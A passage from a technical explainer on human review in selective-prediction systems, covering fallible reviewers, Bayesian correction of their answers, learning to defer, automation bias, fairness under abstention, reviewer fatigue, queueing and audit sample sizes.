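Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings to apply to tasks such as document checking, where many conditions must also hold at once. They warn that the absolute figures may be too optimistic for real data because the benchmark simplifies the task.

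The best limit on checks per deferred grid also varied with image quality. For the standard model, a limit of three saved the most work on legible images, and a limit of eight saved the most on blurred ones. Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether an operator could find a good limit in advance by choosing the one that saved the most work on the validation grids. On the test grids, this limit saved only about half a percentage point less work than the best limit. Compared with no checks, it saved 3.1 percentage points more work on legible images and 11.9 more on blurred ones.

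## Reviewers who make mistakes or do not engage

The coverage gains on birds, skin lesions and Sudoku grids all came from confirmations that were never wrong. Real reviewers misread images, guess or skip the question. A conceptual safeguard is sensitive to wrong answers because it replaces the detector's probability with 1 or 0 based on the reviewer's answer.

In the two-concept example, two "present" answers raise the label probability to 0.97. If reviewers are right 90% of the time on each concept, the true share of positives among cases with two "present" answers is about 0.92, because some of those cases lack one of the concepts.

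### Treating an answer as evidence

The correction is to use the answer to update the detector's probability instead of overwriting it. If the detector gives a concept probability q and the reviewer is right with probability r, Bayes' rule gives

probability after "present" = q × r / (q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r)),

probability after "absent" = q × (1 − r) / (q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × r).

With r at 0.9, a "present" answer moves concept 1 from 0.7 to 0.955, and an "absent" answer moves it to 0.206. Concept 2 moves from 0.6 to 0.931 or 0.143. Putting these values into the averaging formula gives the corrected label probabilities:

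| Reviewer's answers | Share of cases | Label probability if answers are taken as true | Corrected label probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 38.3% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Only concept 1 present | 27.7% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Only concept 2 present | 19.7% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Both absent | 14.3% | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The largest error is in the last row. The detector rated both concepts more likely present than absent, so two "absent" answers from reviewers contradict it and are more likely to be mistakes. If a model treats those answers as true, it outputs "no" with a stated error rate of 3%, but the actual rate is 20%.

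The corrected probabilities still average 0.651, the value before confirmation. An unreliable answer separates positives from negatives less well than a true one, but each final probability is again the share of positives in its group. The earlier calibration argument therefore applies, and so does the guarantee of at least 1 − τ.

The correction reduces coverage. At τ = 0.10, 1,000 such cases turn out as follows:

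| Reviewer and method | Answered | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 540 | 524 | 97.0% |
| Right 90% of the time, answers taken as true | 526 | 466 | 88.6% |
| Right 90% of the time, answers corrected | 383 | 352 | 91.9% |

Without the correction, the model answers almost as many cases as with a perfect reviewer but misses the guaranteed 90% accuracy. With it, the model meets the guarantee but abstains on about 150 more cases. If reviewers are right less than about 87% of the time, two confirmations cannot resolve any of these cases. Two "absent" answers are enough only if reviewers are right about 96% of the time. A second opinion can help. If another equally accurate reviewer, whose errors are independent, also says that both concepts are absent, the label probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

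Reviewers' reliability also affects which concept to ask about. With perfect reviewers, concept 1 has a gain of 0.068 and concept 2 has a gain of 0.033. If reviewers answer 80% of questions about concept 1 correctly and all questions about concept 2 correctly, the gain of concept 1 falls to 0.022, so it is better to ask about concept 2 first.

The formulas assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. But a blurred photograph can mislead both, so the operator should measure r on cases the system would send to a reviewer. Measuring r precisely takes many answers. If a reviewer gets 90 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether this reviewer can resolve any of the cases above. If reviewers miss the concept more often than they report it when it is absent, the operator needs separate reliabilities for cases with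 and without the concept.

Certifying the combined pipeline doesn't require knowing r, because reviewers' mistakes already count in the test and can make a threshold fail.

### When mistakes fall on the concept that matters

Average accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a reviewer is. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections on their fictional robots from a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model, which looked at the image and was right on about 80% of concepts overall. The table shows the change in the standard concept model's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over limits of one, three and all concepts.

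| Source of corrections | Concepts from the rule that determines the type | Concepts visible in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| True values | +7.4 | +6.9 |
| Simulated expert | +2.6 | +3.8 |
| Language model | −0.8 | +2.9 |

Skirzyński and colleagues report that the expert recovered 42% of the possible gain and the language model 11%, though the averages in their table imply about 45% and 15%. The difference came from one concept, whether the robot has knees. The detector could not recognise knees, so this concept needed correcting most often, and the language model did no better than chance on it. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers on knees alone, the gains swapped too.

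In the same test, asking the expert more questions can lower accuracy. With the concepts from the rule, the model was 84.5% accurate without help. Accuracy rose to 88.6% when the simulated expert corrected up to one concept, but was only 86.6% with up to three corrections and 86.0% when all concepts were corrected. With true values, it stayed near 92% at every limit. This is probably because the first question usually went to a concept the detector had wrong, while later answers, which were right only 80% of the time, often replaced more accurate detector predictions. Updating by Bayes' rule limits this loss. If the detector gives a concept a probability of 0.98 and an expert who is right 80% of the time says it is absent, the probability falls only to 0.92.

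These models never abstained, but an operator who wants to use a language model as a cheap reviewer can still apply the results by measuring the model's accuracy separately on each concept the system asks about most.

### Learning which concepts to ask about

A system can also use past answers to learn where a person is more reliable than the detector. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) uses learning to defer for each concept as well as for the final label. Each concept's detector can output "present", "absent" or "defer". The loss is the same as for whole cases, with a penalty λ between 0 and 1 for asking the person, and is summed over all concepts and the label. If the detector's best answer is right with probability p and the person's with probability r, the system should therefore ask only when r − p exceeds λ.

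Training again uses a smooth surrogate that gives each output a positive score s. For each concept, the surrogate loss is

−log s(true value) − (1 − λ) × log s(defer), if the person was right, and

−log s(true value) − λ × [log s(present) + log s(absent)], if the person was wrong.

The second line pushes the model towards answering for itself where people tend to err. At the minimum, the score for each value is proportional to its probability plus λ(1 − r), and the score for "defer" is proportional to (1 − λ)r. "Defer" therefore has the highest score exactly when r − p exceeds λ, where p is the probability of the most likely value. Suppose the detector gives a concept a probability of 0.7 and the person is right 90% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the scores are proportional to 0.71 for "present", 0.31 for "absent" and 0.81 for "defer", so the system defers. At λ = 0.25, they are proportional to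 0.725, 0.325 and 0.675, so it answers "present".

The method differs from a conceptual safeguard in two ways. Its loss weights mistakes on all concepts equally, so it may request human review of a concept that hardly affects the label. It also treats the person's answer as final, because the loss affects when the system requests an answer but does not discount the answer afterwards.

Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On synthetic data with people who were always right, the system handed over every case when λ, the penalty for deferring to a person, was below 0.05, because a person who makes no mistakes is more accurate than any uncertain detector. The model decided about 30% of the labels itself at λ = 0.05 and about 83% at λ = 0.15. An ordinary network trained to defer decided 6% and 55% at the same values of λ.

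The second dataset consisted of photographs in ten categories, with real people's labels for the category and simulated people who never erred on the concepts. The 16 concepts could not separate some categories, such as deer and cats. With no charge for deferring, system accuracy was as follows:

| What the system can defer | System accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concepts and label | 98.4% |
| Label only | 91.9% |
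| Concepts only | 90.7% |
| Label only, ordinary network | 94.7% |

The full system assigned about 82% of the labels itself. Both kinds of help contributed. When λ rose to 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the ordinary network's 87.8%.

The third test, on photographs of birds, is the most relevant to fallible reviewers. Pugnana and colleagues generated the human answers on 112 concepts from the confidence that the original annotators had recorded, so some answers were wrong. Letting the system defer on concepts brought no clear benefit over letting it defer only on the species. Accuracy on the concepts levelled off at about 94.9%, or nearly six wrong concepts per bird. Deferring on concepts could still help in individual cases. For one sparrow half hidden by grass, the system asked about five of the 112 concepts, and the answers corrected its prediction of the species.

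### Reviewers who are unsure

Annotators often know when they may be wrong. A yes/no question doesn't record this knowledge, and a "cannot tell" option records only part of it. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when people give a probability instead.

They first used bird annotations in which people had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use a "probably" answer, an operator has to choose a probability for it, and that choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. In the two-concept example, suppose concept 2 is definitely present and the reviewer says that concept 1 is probably present. If "probably" means 0.9, the label probability is 0.91 and the model answers at τ = 0.10, but if it means 0.7, the label probability is 0.80 and the model abstains.

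Collins and colleagues then asked 89 people to annotate two bird photographs each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour, participants picked the values they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each was. The researchers deliberately included many photographs that concept models got wrong. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, although this was partly because they correctly gave zero probability to rare values such as purple. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and 0 and 100 were the most common answers.

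When the researchers gave these probabilities to concept models, some answers corrected wrong predictions, but others turned correct predictions into wrong ones. The models had trouble partly because they had been trained mostly on concept values labeled as certain. Training on uncertain concept labels helped, but in simulations too much uncertainty during training made the models worse.

A conceptual safeguard can handle uncertain answers without such training, because its averaging formula accepts any probability. But it is still vulnerable to overconfidence. A reviewer who rounds 0.9 up to 1 causes the same error as in the opening calculation. The operator can reduce this error by checking how often a concept was present in past cases where reviewers gave it 0.9, and using that frequency instead. Each confirmation also takes longer when reviewers give probabilities instead of yes/no answers.

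### People who leave the concepts alone

Reviewers may also not respond at all. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts were features that leave room for opinion, such as time pressure or a request to reply. In the second, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart using visible features such as a striped chest.

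Each model used six concepts. Every participant classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four levels of support:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

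On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support. Letting people change the concepts as well as see them raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. Seeing the concepts helped with some of the model's mistakes. When the model got an email wrong, people who saw the label and the concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label.

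People did change wrong concepts more often than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones in place:

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

At these rates, editing makes the concepts more accurate overall only if more than about 29% of them were wrong to begin with for emails, or about 13% for sparrows. People may have made some of the changes just to see how the prediction changed, since the interface showed them this. For emails, "wrong" means only that the model's output differed from the labels given by the dataset's annotators.

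On sparrows, participants were right on 88% of the items where they changed a concept and on 79% of the others. There was no such difference on emails. Leaving out the people who never changed anything raised accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. More motivated participants may have chosen to change concepts, which would explain part of this gain. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains all of the gain, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

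These studies bear on conceptual safeguards only indirectly. The participants made the final decision themselves, the model never abstained, and nobody asked them about a particular concept. They had to notice a mistake among six prefilled values. With a safeguard, the reviewer gets a specific question and the system can wait for the answer. This prevents a third of reviewers from ignoring the question, but they can still click through it. If the form shows the detector's guess and counts an unchanged value as confirmed, the calculation treats a wrong guess that nobody examined as certain. A form that starts blank at least requires the reviewer to enter an answer.

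### What reviewers see before they answer

Experiments on whole-case deferral offer some evidence on whether to show the model's guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's guess was right on half of them. With each image, people saw the guess, a note that the model had deferred, both, or neither.

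People classified 58.4% of images correctly when they saw no message and 61.9% when they saw only the note about deferral. The researchers suggest that the note led people to expect a hard image and concentrate. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Without the note, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and an incorrect one lowered it by 8.7, because people tended to be unsure about the same images as the model.

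If those two effects stayed the same, showing the guess would help only where the model is right on more than 63% of deferred images. Before the researchers balanced the sample, their model was right on 57.7%. A detector whose probability is near 0.5 is in a similar position, and the concepts a safeguard refers to reviewers often have such probabilities. Hiding the detector's guess is therefore a sensible default. It also helps keep the reviewer's mistakes independent of the detector's, as the Bayesian correction assumes.

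An operator can also show the guess selectively. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting risk before trial. People first gave their own estimate, and the system showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than theirs. Their predictions were better than when the system always showed the score.

Telling people that a model has abstained can do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI made a separate prediction for each condition. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other, the system replaced all the wrong predictions and a few right ones with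 a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the predictions selected for withholding.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their original level but left missed treatments about as common as when the AI was wrong. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or they may have been thinking more about the conditions that the AI did predict. Tiredness could also have contributed, since every clinician completed the cases without AI first.

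This arrangement resembles concept confirmation more closely than the wildlife study does, because the AI answers some questions about a case and leaves others open. A reviewer who sees the detector's confident findings next to one open question might lean towards answering "absent" in the same way. An "absent" answer would then be weaker evidence than a "present" one. With the error rates in the last column, an "absent" answer would lower a probability of 0.5 only to 0.42.

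The mix of cases can affect reviewers too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Half the images were smooth in one group, 90% in another and 10% in the third. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the others. People did worse on whichever kind was common. They recognised 62% of smooth galaxies when most images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were.

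This is the opposite of the usual finding in baggage screening and mammography, where people miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues found signs that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. The longer the run had been, the less often people in the unbalanced groups were right when they switched to the other answer. A safeguard could produce such runs if its detector is unsure about streaks mainly on lesions without them, because reviewers would keep answering "absent". Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the cases may be unevenly mixed, but they did not test whether this helps.

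## Checking the system in use: groups, change and workload

A certificate describes a system as it was during testing. Judging the system months later requires evidence from the cases it now handles. Average accuracy is not enough, because it can meet the target even when the model is inaccurate for one group of patients.

### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Doctors often drain fluid around the lung with a chest tube. A model trained to detect the fluid on X-rays may therefore rely on the tube and, with high confidence, misclassify patients who have fluid but no tube. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that these patients matter most, since they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

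Suppose a hospital's model reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show fluid in a patient without a tube.

| | All patients | Fluid but no tube | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 88.4% | 65.0% | 91.0% |
| Answers with abstention | 650 | 50 | 600 |
| Right answers | 624 | 30 | 594 |
| Selective accuracy | 96.0% | 60.0% | 99.0% |

Abstention raises average accuracy above a 95% target. But it lowers accuracy for patients with fluid and no tube, and the gap between them and the other patients widens from 26 to 39 percentage points. These patients receive 50 of the 650 answers but 20 of the 26 wrong ones.

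The threshold sends low-confidence cases to reviewers, whether the model is right or wrong about them. Among patients with fluid but no tube, it sends 35 right answers and only 15 errors. The model is confident about the other 20 errors in this group, so reviewers never see those X-rays. Among the other patients, the threshold sends reviewers 75 of the 81 errors.

The model's probabilities could still be calibrated over all patients. If they were also calibrated within each group, the earlier proof would apply to each group separately, and neither group's selective accuracy could be below 1 − τ.

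Jones and colleagues tested five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all of them as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often did not benefit:

- On photographs of people labelled by hair colour, that group's accuracy fell.
- On three datasets, including the chest X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to 50%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

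They also compared each model with a reference that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. In the hospital example, this reference would be about 85% accurate for patients with fluid but no tube, instead of 60%. The real models did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. An operator cannot use the reference, because it requires knowing which answers are right.

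A theorem in the same paper explains part of the pattern. It uses the model's confidence, counted as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If a group's values have a symmetric distribution of a common shape, such as the normal distribution, a stricter threshold raises the group's accuracy when the model gets at least half of the group right without abstaining, and lowers it otherwise. Lopsided distributions can behave differently. On two of the datasets, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, then rose before falling as coverage declined.

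### Later findings and the cost of remedies

*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates, found that abstention lowered error rates but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. Methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

Groups can also differ in coverage. In the hospital example, the model answers for 50% of patients with fluid and no tube, compared with 67% of the other patients. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could abuse abstention by deferring people it would rather not serve.

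Abstention can also help fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier that must decide every case cannot always satisfy certain criteria, such as equal error rates across groups. It also notes that most existing methods check only broad groups and can miss disparities within them.

One remedy is to train the model with *Group DRO*, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. It requires group labels during training but not afterwards. Jones and colleagues found that, in models trained this way, abstention consistently raised the worst group's accuracy, at a rate close to the random reference. The retrained model needs its own certificate, and its coverage at the target may be higher or lower than before.

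For models that predict numbers, *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves that every group's error falls as coverage falls if the features the model uses contain everything about group membership that is relevant to the outcome.

Changing the threshold usually lowers coverage. No threshold brings the patients with fluid but no tube to 95% accuracy, so the model would have to abstain on all of them. Abstaining on these patients alone would lower coverage only from 65% to 60%. But the hospital doesn't know in advance who has fluid, so it would have to withhold every "no fluid" answer for patients without a tube. If 400 of the other answers are of this kind, coverage falls to 23%. Using the strictest group's threshold for everyone can lower coverage even more, as it did in Zhou and Wang's simulation.

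### Changes in the cases and the model's confidence

An operator can monitor coverage every day without labels. If a clinic's model normally classifies 55% of images and refers the rest to people, chance alone will rarely move coverage by more than about three percentage points in a batch of 1,000. A larger drop suggests the images have become harder to classify or less like those the model was trained on.

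Rising coverage can be a warning too. Suppose new camera software increases contrast and makes the clinic's model more confident. Of every 1,000 images, 100 move from inside the abstention band to just outside it, and the model classifies 85 of those correctly. At τ = 0.10, coverage rises from 55% to 65%, but selective accuracy falls from 95.3% to 93.7%.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) separates changes in the input from changes in performance for software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements. Lonkar proposes tracking image quality, the mix of documents and the share of unfamiliar layouts, and labelling a sample of cases when these change. Only the labels can show whether accuracy has fallen. Lonkar does not test these measures or report data on how well they work.

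### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also examined 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small photographs. For 18 of them (under 1%), accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so passing such checks does not rule out a decline.

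Two recent methods adjust deferral to these changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents FALCON, which assumes that a reviewer's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve as the workload builds. Each deferral tires the reviewer for later cases, so FALCON uses reinforcement learning to choose deferrals over a whole session while keeping their total within set limits.

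The tests used simulated reviewers on four image datasets, in sessions of 100 or 200 cases. The table gives accuracy on photographs in 100 categories, averaged over all levels of coverage. None of the methods had been trained specifically on the fatigue pattern in the test.

| Reviewer's accuracy during the session | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Peaks after about 40 cases, then declines gradually | 76.2% | 71.6% |
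| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 71.7% | 67.5% |

FALCON also did best in a test on colon-tissue images that used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readings. On that curve, the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. In all of these tests, however, the simulated reviewers' accuracy depended only on their workload, so difficult cases tired them no more than easy ones, and they did not recover during a session.

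Mou and colleagues keep the rule q ≥ p but let q, the reviewer's chance of being right, change over time, without assuming a particular fatigue curve. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a session. Another uses a recurrent network, which stores information about earlier cases and about whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right.

They tested both versions on photographs in ten categories, with simulated reviewers who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. They also replayed those annotators' actual answers. The table compares the recurrent version with ordinary learning to defer, which does not account for time.

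| Annotator's pattern | Ordinary deferral | Recurrent version | Gain with real answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect for 120 images, then a sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 |
| A temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 |
| Improves, then declines later on | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 (not significant) |

Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from the pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy.

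In a test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varied over the week. They took the weekly pattern from a study of 117,402 reports but exaggerated it, because at its realistic size it was too small to change which cases the system deferred. The chance that the system ranked an X-ray with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The test shows that the method can follow large changes in accuracy, but it doesn't show that hospitals would benefit.

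An adaptive rule also changes which cases the model answers. In the earlier 1,000-case example, if tiredness reduced reviewers' accuracy from 95% to 55% on the 100 cases at confidence 0.60, an adaptive system would let the model answer those cases, and five more decisions would be right than if the tired reviewers had made them. But selective accuracy would fall from 93.9% to 90.5%. An operator who guarantees the accuracy of the model's answers therefore has to certify the adaptive rule, including how it behaves when reviewers are tired.

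### When people cannot keep up

A small fall in coverage can cause long delays even before a reviewer reaches full capacity. Suppose a system with 60% coverage receives 20 cases an hour and sends eight to a reviewer who can handle ten. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. If coverage falls to 52.5%, 9.5 cases an hour need review and the average rises to two hours. At 50% coverage or below, the queue keeps growing.

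Pressure to work faster may also lower accuracy. In the 1,000-case example, if hurrying reduced people's accuracy on the 300 deferred cases from 92% to 85%, system accuracy would fall from 96.1% to 94.0%, even though the model's selective accuracy would not change.

The clinic's certified setting, τ = 0.05, sends 700 of every 1,000 images to dermatologists. Raising τ to 0.10 would help clear a backlog by letting the model answer at lower confidence, which would reduce this number to 450. However, only 92% of the 250 additional answers were right in the clinic's test. The looser setting also failed certification, and the certificate for τ = 0.05 does not cover answers given at τ = 0.10.

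Even if the clinic certified both settings in advance, it would still have to certify the switching rule as part of the system, using whole days of data. Queues tend to be longest when many cases are hard, so the clinic would switch to the looser threshold on the days when that threshold is riskiest. A certificate based on a sample of all days does not cover a threshold that the clinic uses only on busy ones.

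Adding reviewers or delaying less urgent cases does not change the model's unaided answers, so the certificate for those answers remains valid. Lonkar proposes treating review capacity as a limit from the start, alongside the limits on errors. If the clinic's dermatologists can review only 600 of every 1,000 images, no certified threshold meets both the capacity and error limits, and the system does not qualify for automatic use.

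### The audit procedure

An operator can check a running system in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the cases the model answered and have experts label them without seeing its answers. This is the only step that can find confident errors.
2. Score unaided and confirmed answers separately. A fall among confirmed answers alone points to the reviewers, the questions or the way the model uses the replies.
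3. Plant cases with known answers among those sent to reviewers. They should resemble real deferred cases and appear throughout the session, so that the results can reveal tiredness.
4. Track coverage and accuracy by group. For small groups, label a larger share of cases, then weight the results so that the overall average still reflects the real mix.
5. Decide in advance what triggers recertification, who can stop the system and which earlier version will replace it.

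For the third step, Lonkar suggests measuring how often reviewers accept a wrong output and how often they change a right one. Suppose a reviewer is normally right on 90% of deferred cases, and the operator investigates after 16 or more errors in 100 planted cases. A reviewer whose accuracy is unchanged would be investigated 4% of the time, and one whose accuracy has fallen to 80% would be investigated 87% of the time. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions. An operator who also uses them for audits should tell reviewers.

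Lonkar's list of changes that require a new qualification includes changes to the model, its instructions, image processing and the threshold. New document types and large changes in scan quality should also trigger a review. For a system with human confirmation, the operator should also list changes to the questions, the reviewers or the length of their shifts.

### How many cases an audit needs

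Suppose a system was 99% accurate when certified, and the operator wants to notice if accuracy falls to 97%. Errors would then rise from one to three in every 100 answers. The operator chooses a sample size and a number of errors that will raise an alarm. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm in each case:

| Answers audited | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 99% accuracy | Chance of an alarm at 97% accuracy |
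|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 or more | 2% | 35% |
| 200 | 5 or more | 5% | 72% |
| 400 | 8 or more | 5% | 91% |
| 400 | 10 or more | 1% | 76% |

About 400 audited answers are therefore enough to detect the fall nine times out of ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Under Lonkar's sample-size formula, used earlier for certification samples, 99 answers without an error would show that accuracy is at least 97%. However, a system that is still 99% accurate would pass that test only 37% of the time.

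Repeated audits make a false alarm more likely. With an alarm at eight errors, a system that stays 99% accurate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly audits. With an alarm at ten, the chance is 9%, but each audit is less likely to catch a real fall in accuracy. An operator can set the alarm at eight and, if it goes off, label a second sample before stopping the system.

The operator needs 400 answers for each category it wants to check. Monitoring unaided and confirmed answers separately therefore takes 800, and each patient group needs its own sample. A clinic that receives 1,000 images a month and gives confirmed answers on 200 of them needs two months to collect 400 confirmed answers, even if it audits every one. The figure of 400 assumes that cases are independent. Several images from one patient, or several invoices from one supplier, provide less information than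 the same number of unrelated cases.

An audit that raises no alarm does not recertify the system. If the alarm is set at eight errors in 400 answers, seven errors would not trigger it, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate would be about 3.3%, above the 1% that 99% accuracy allows. To certify 99% accuracy again, the operator needs a new certification set of the size that the original procedure requires.
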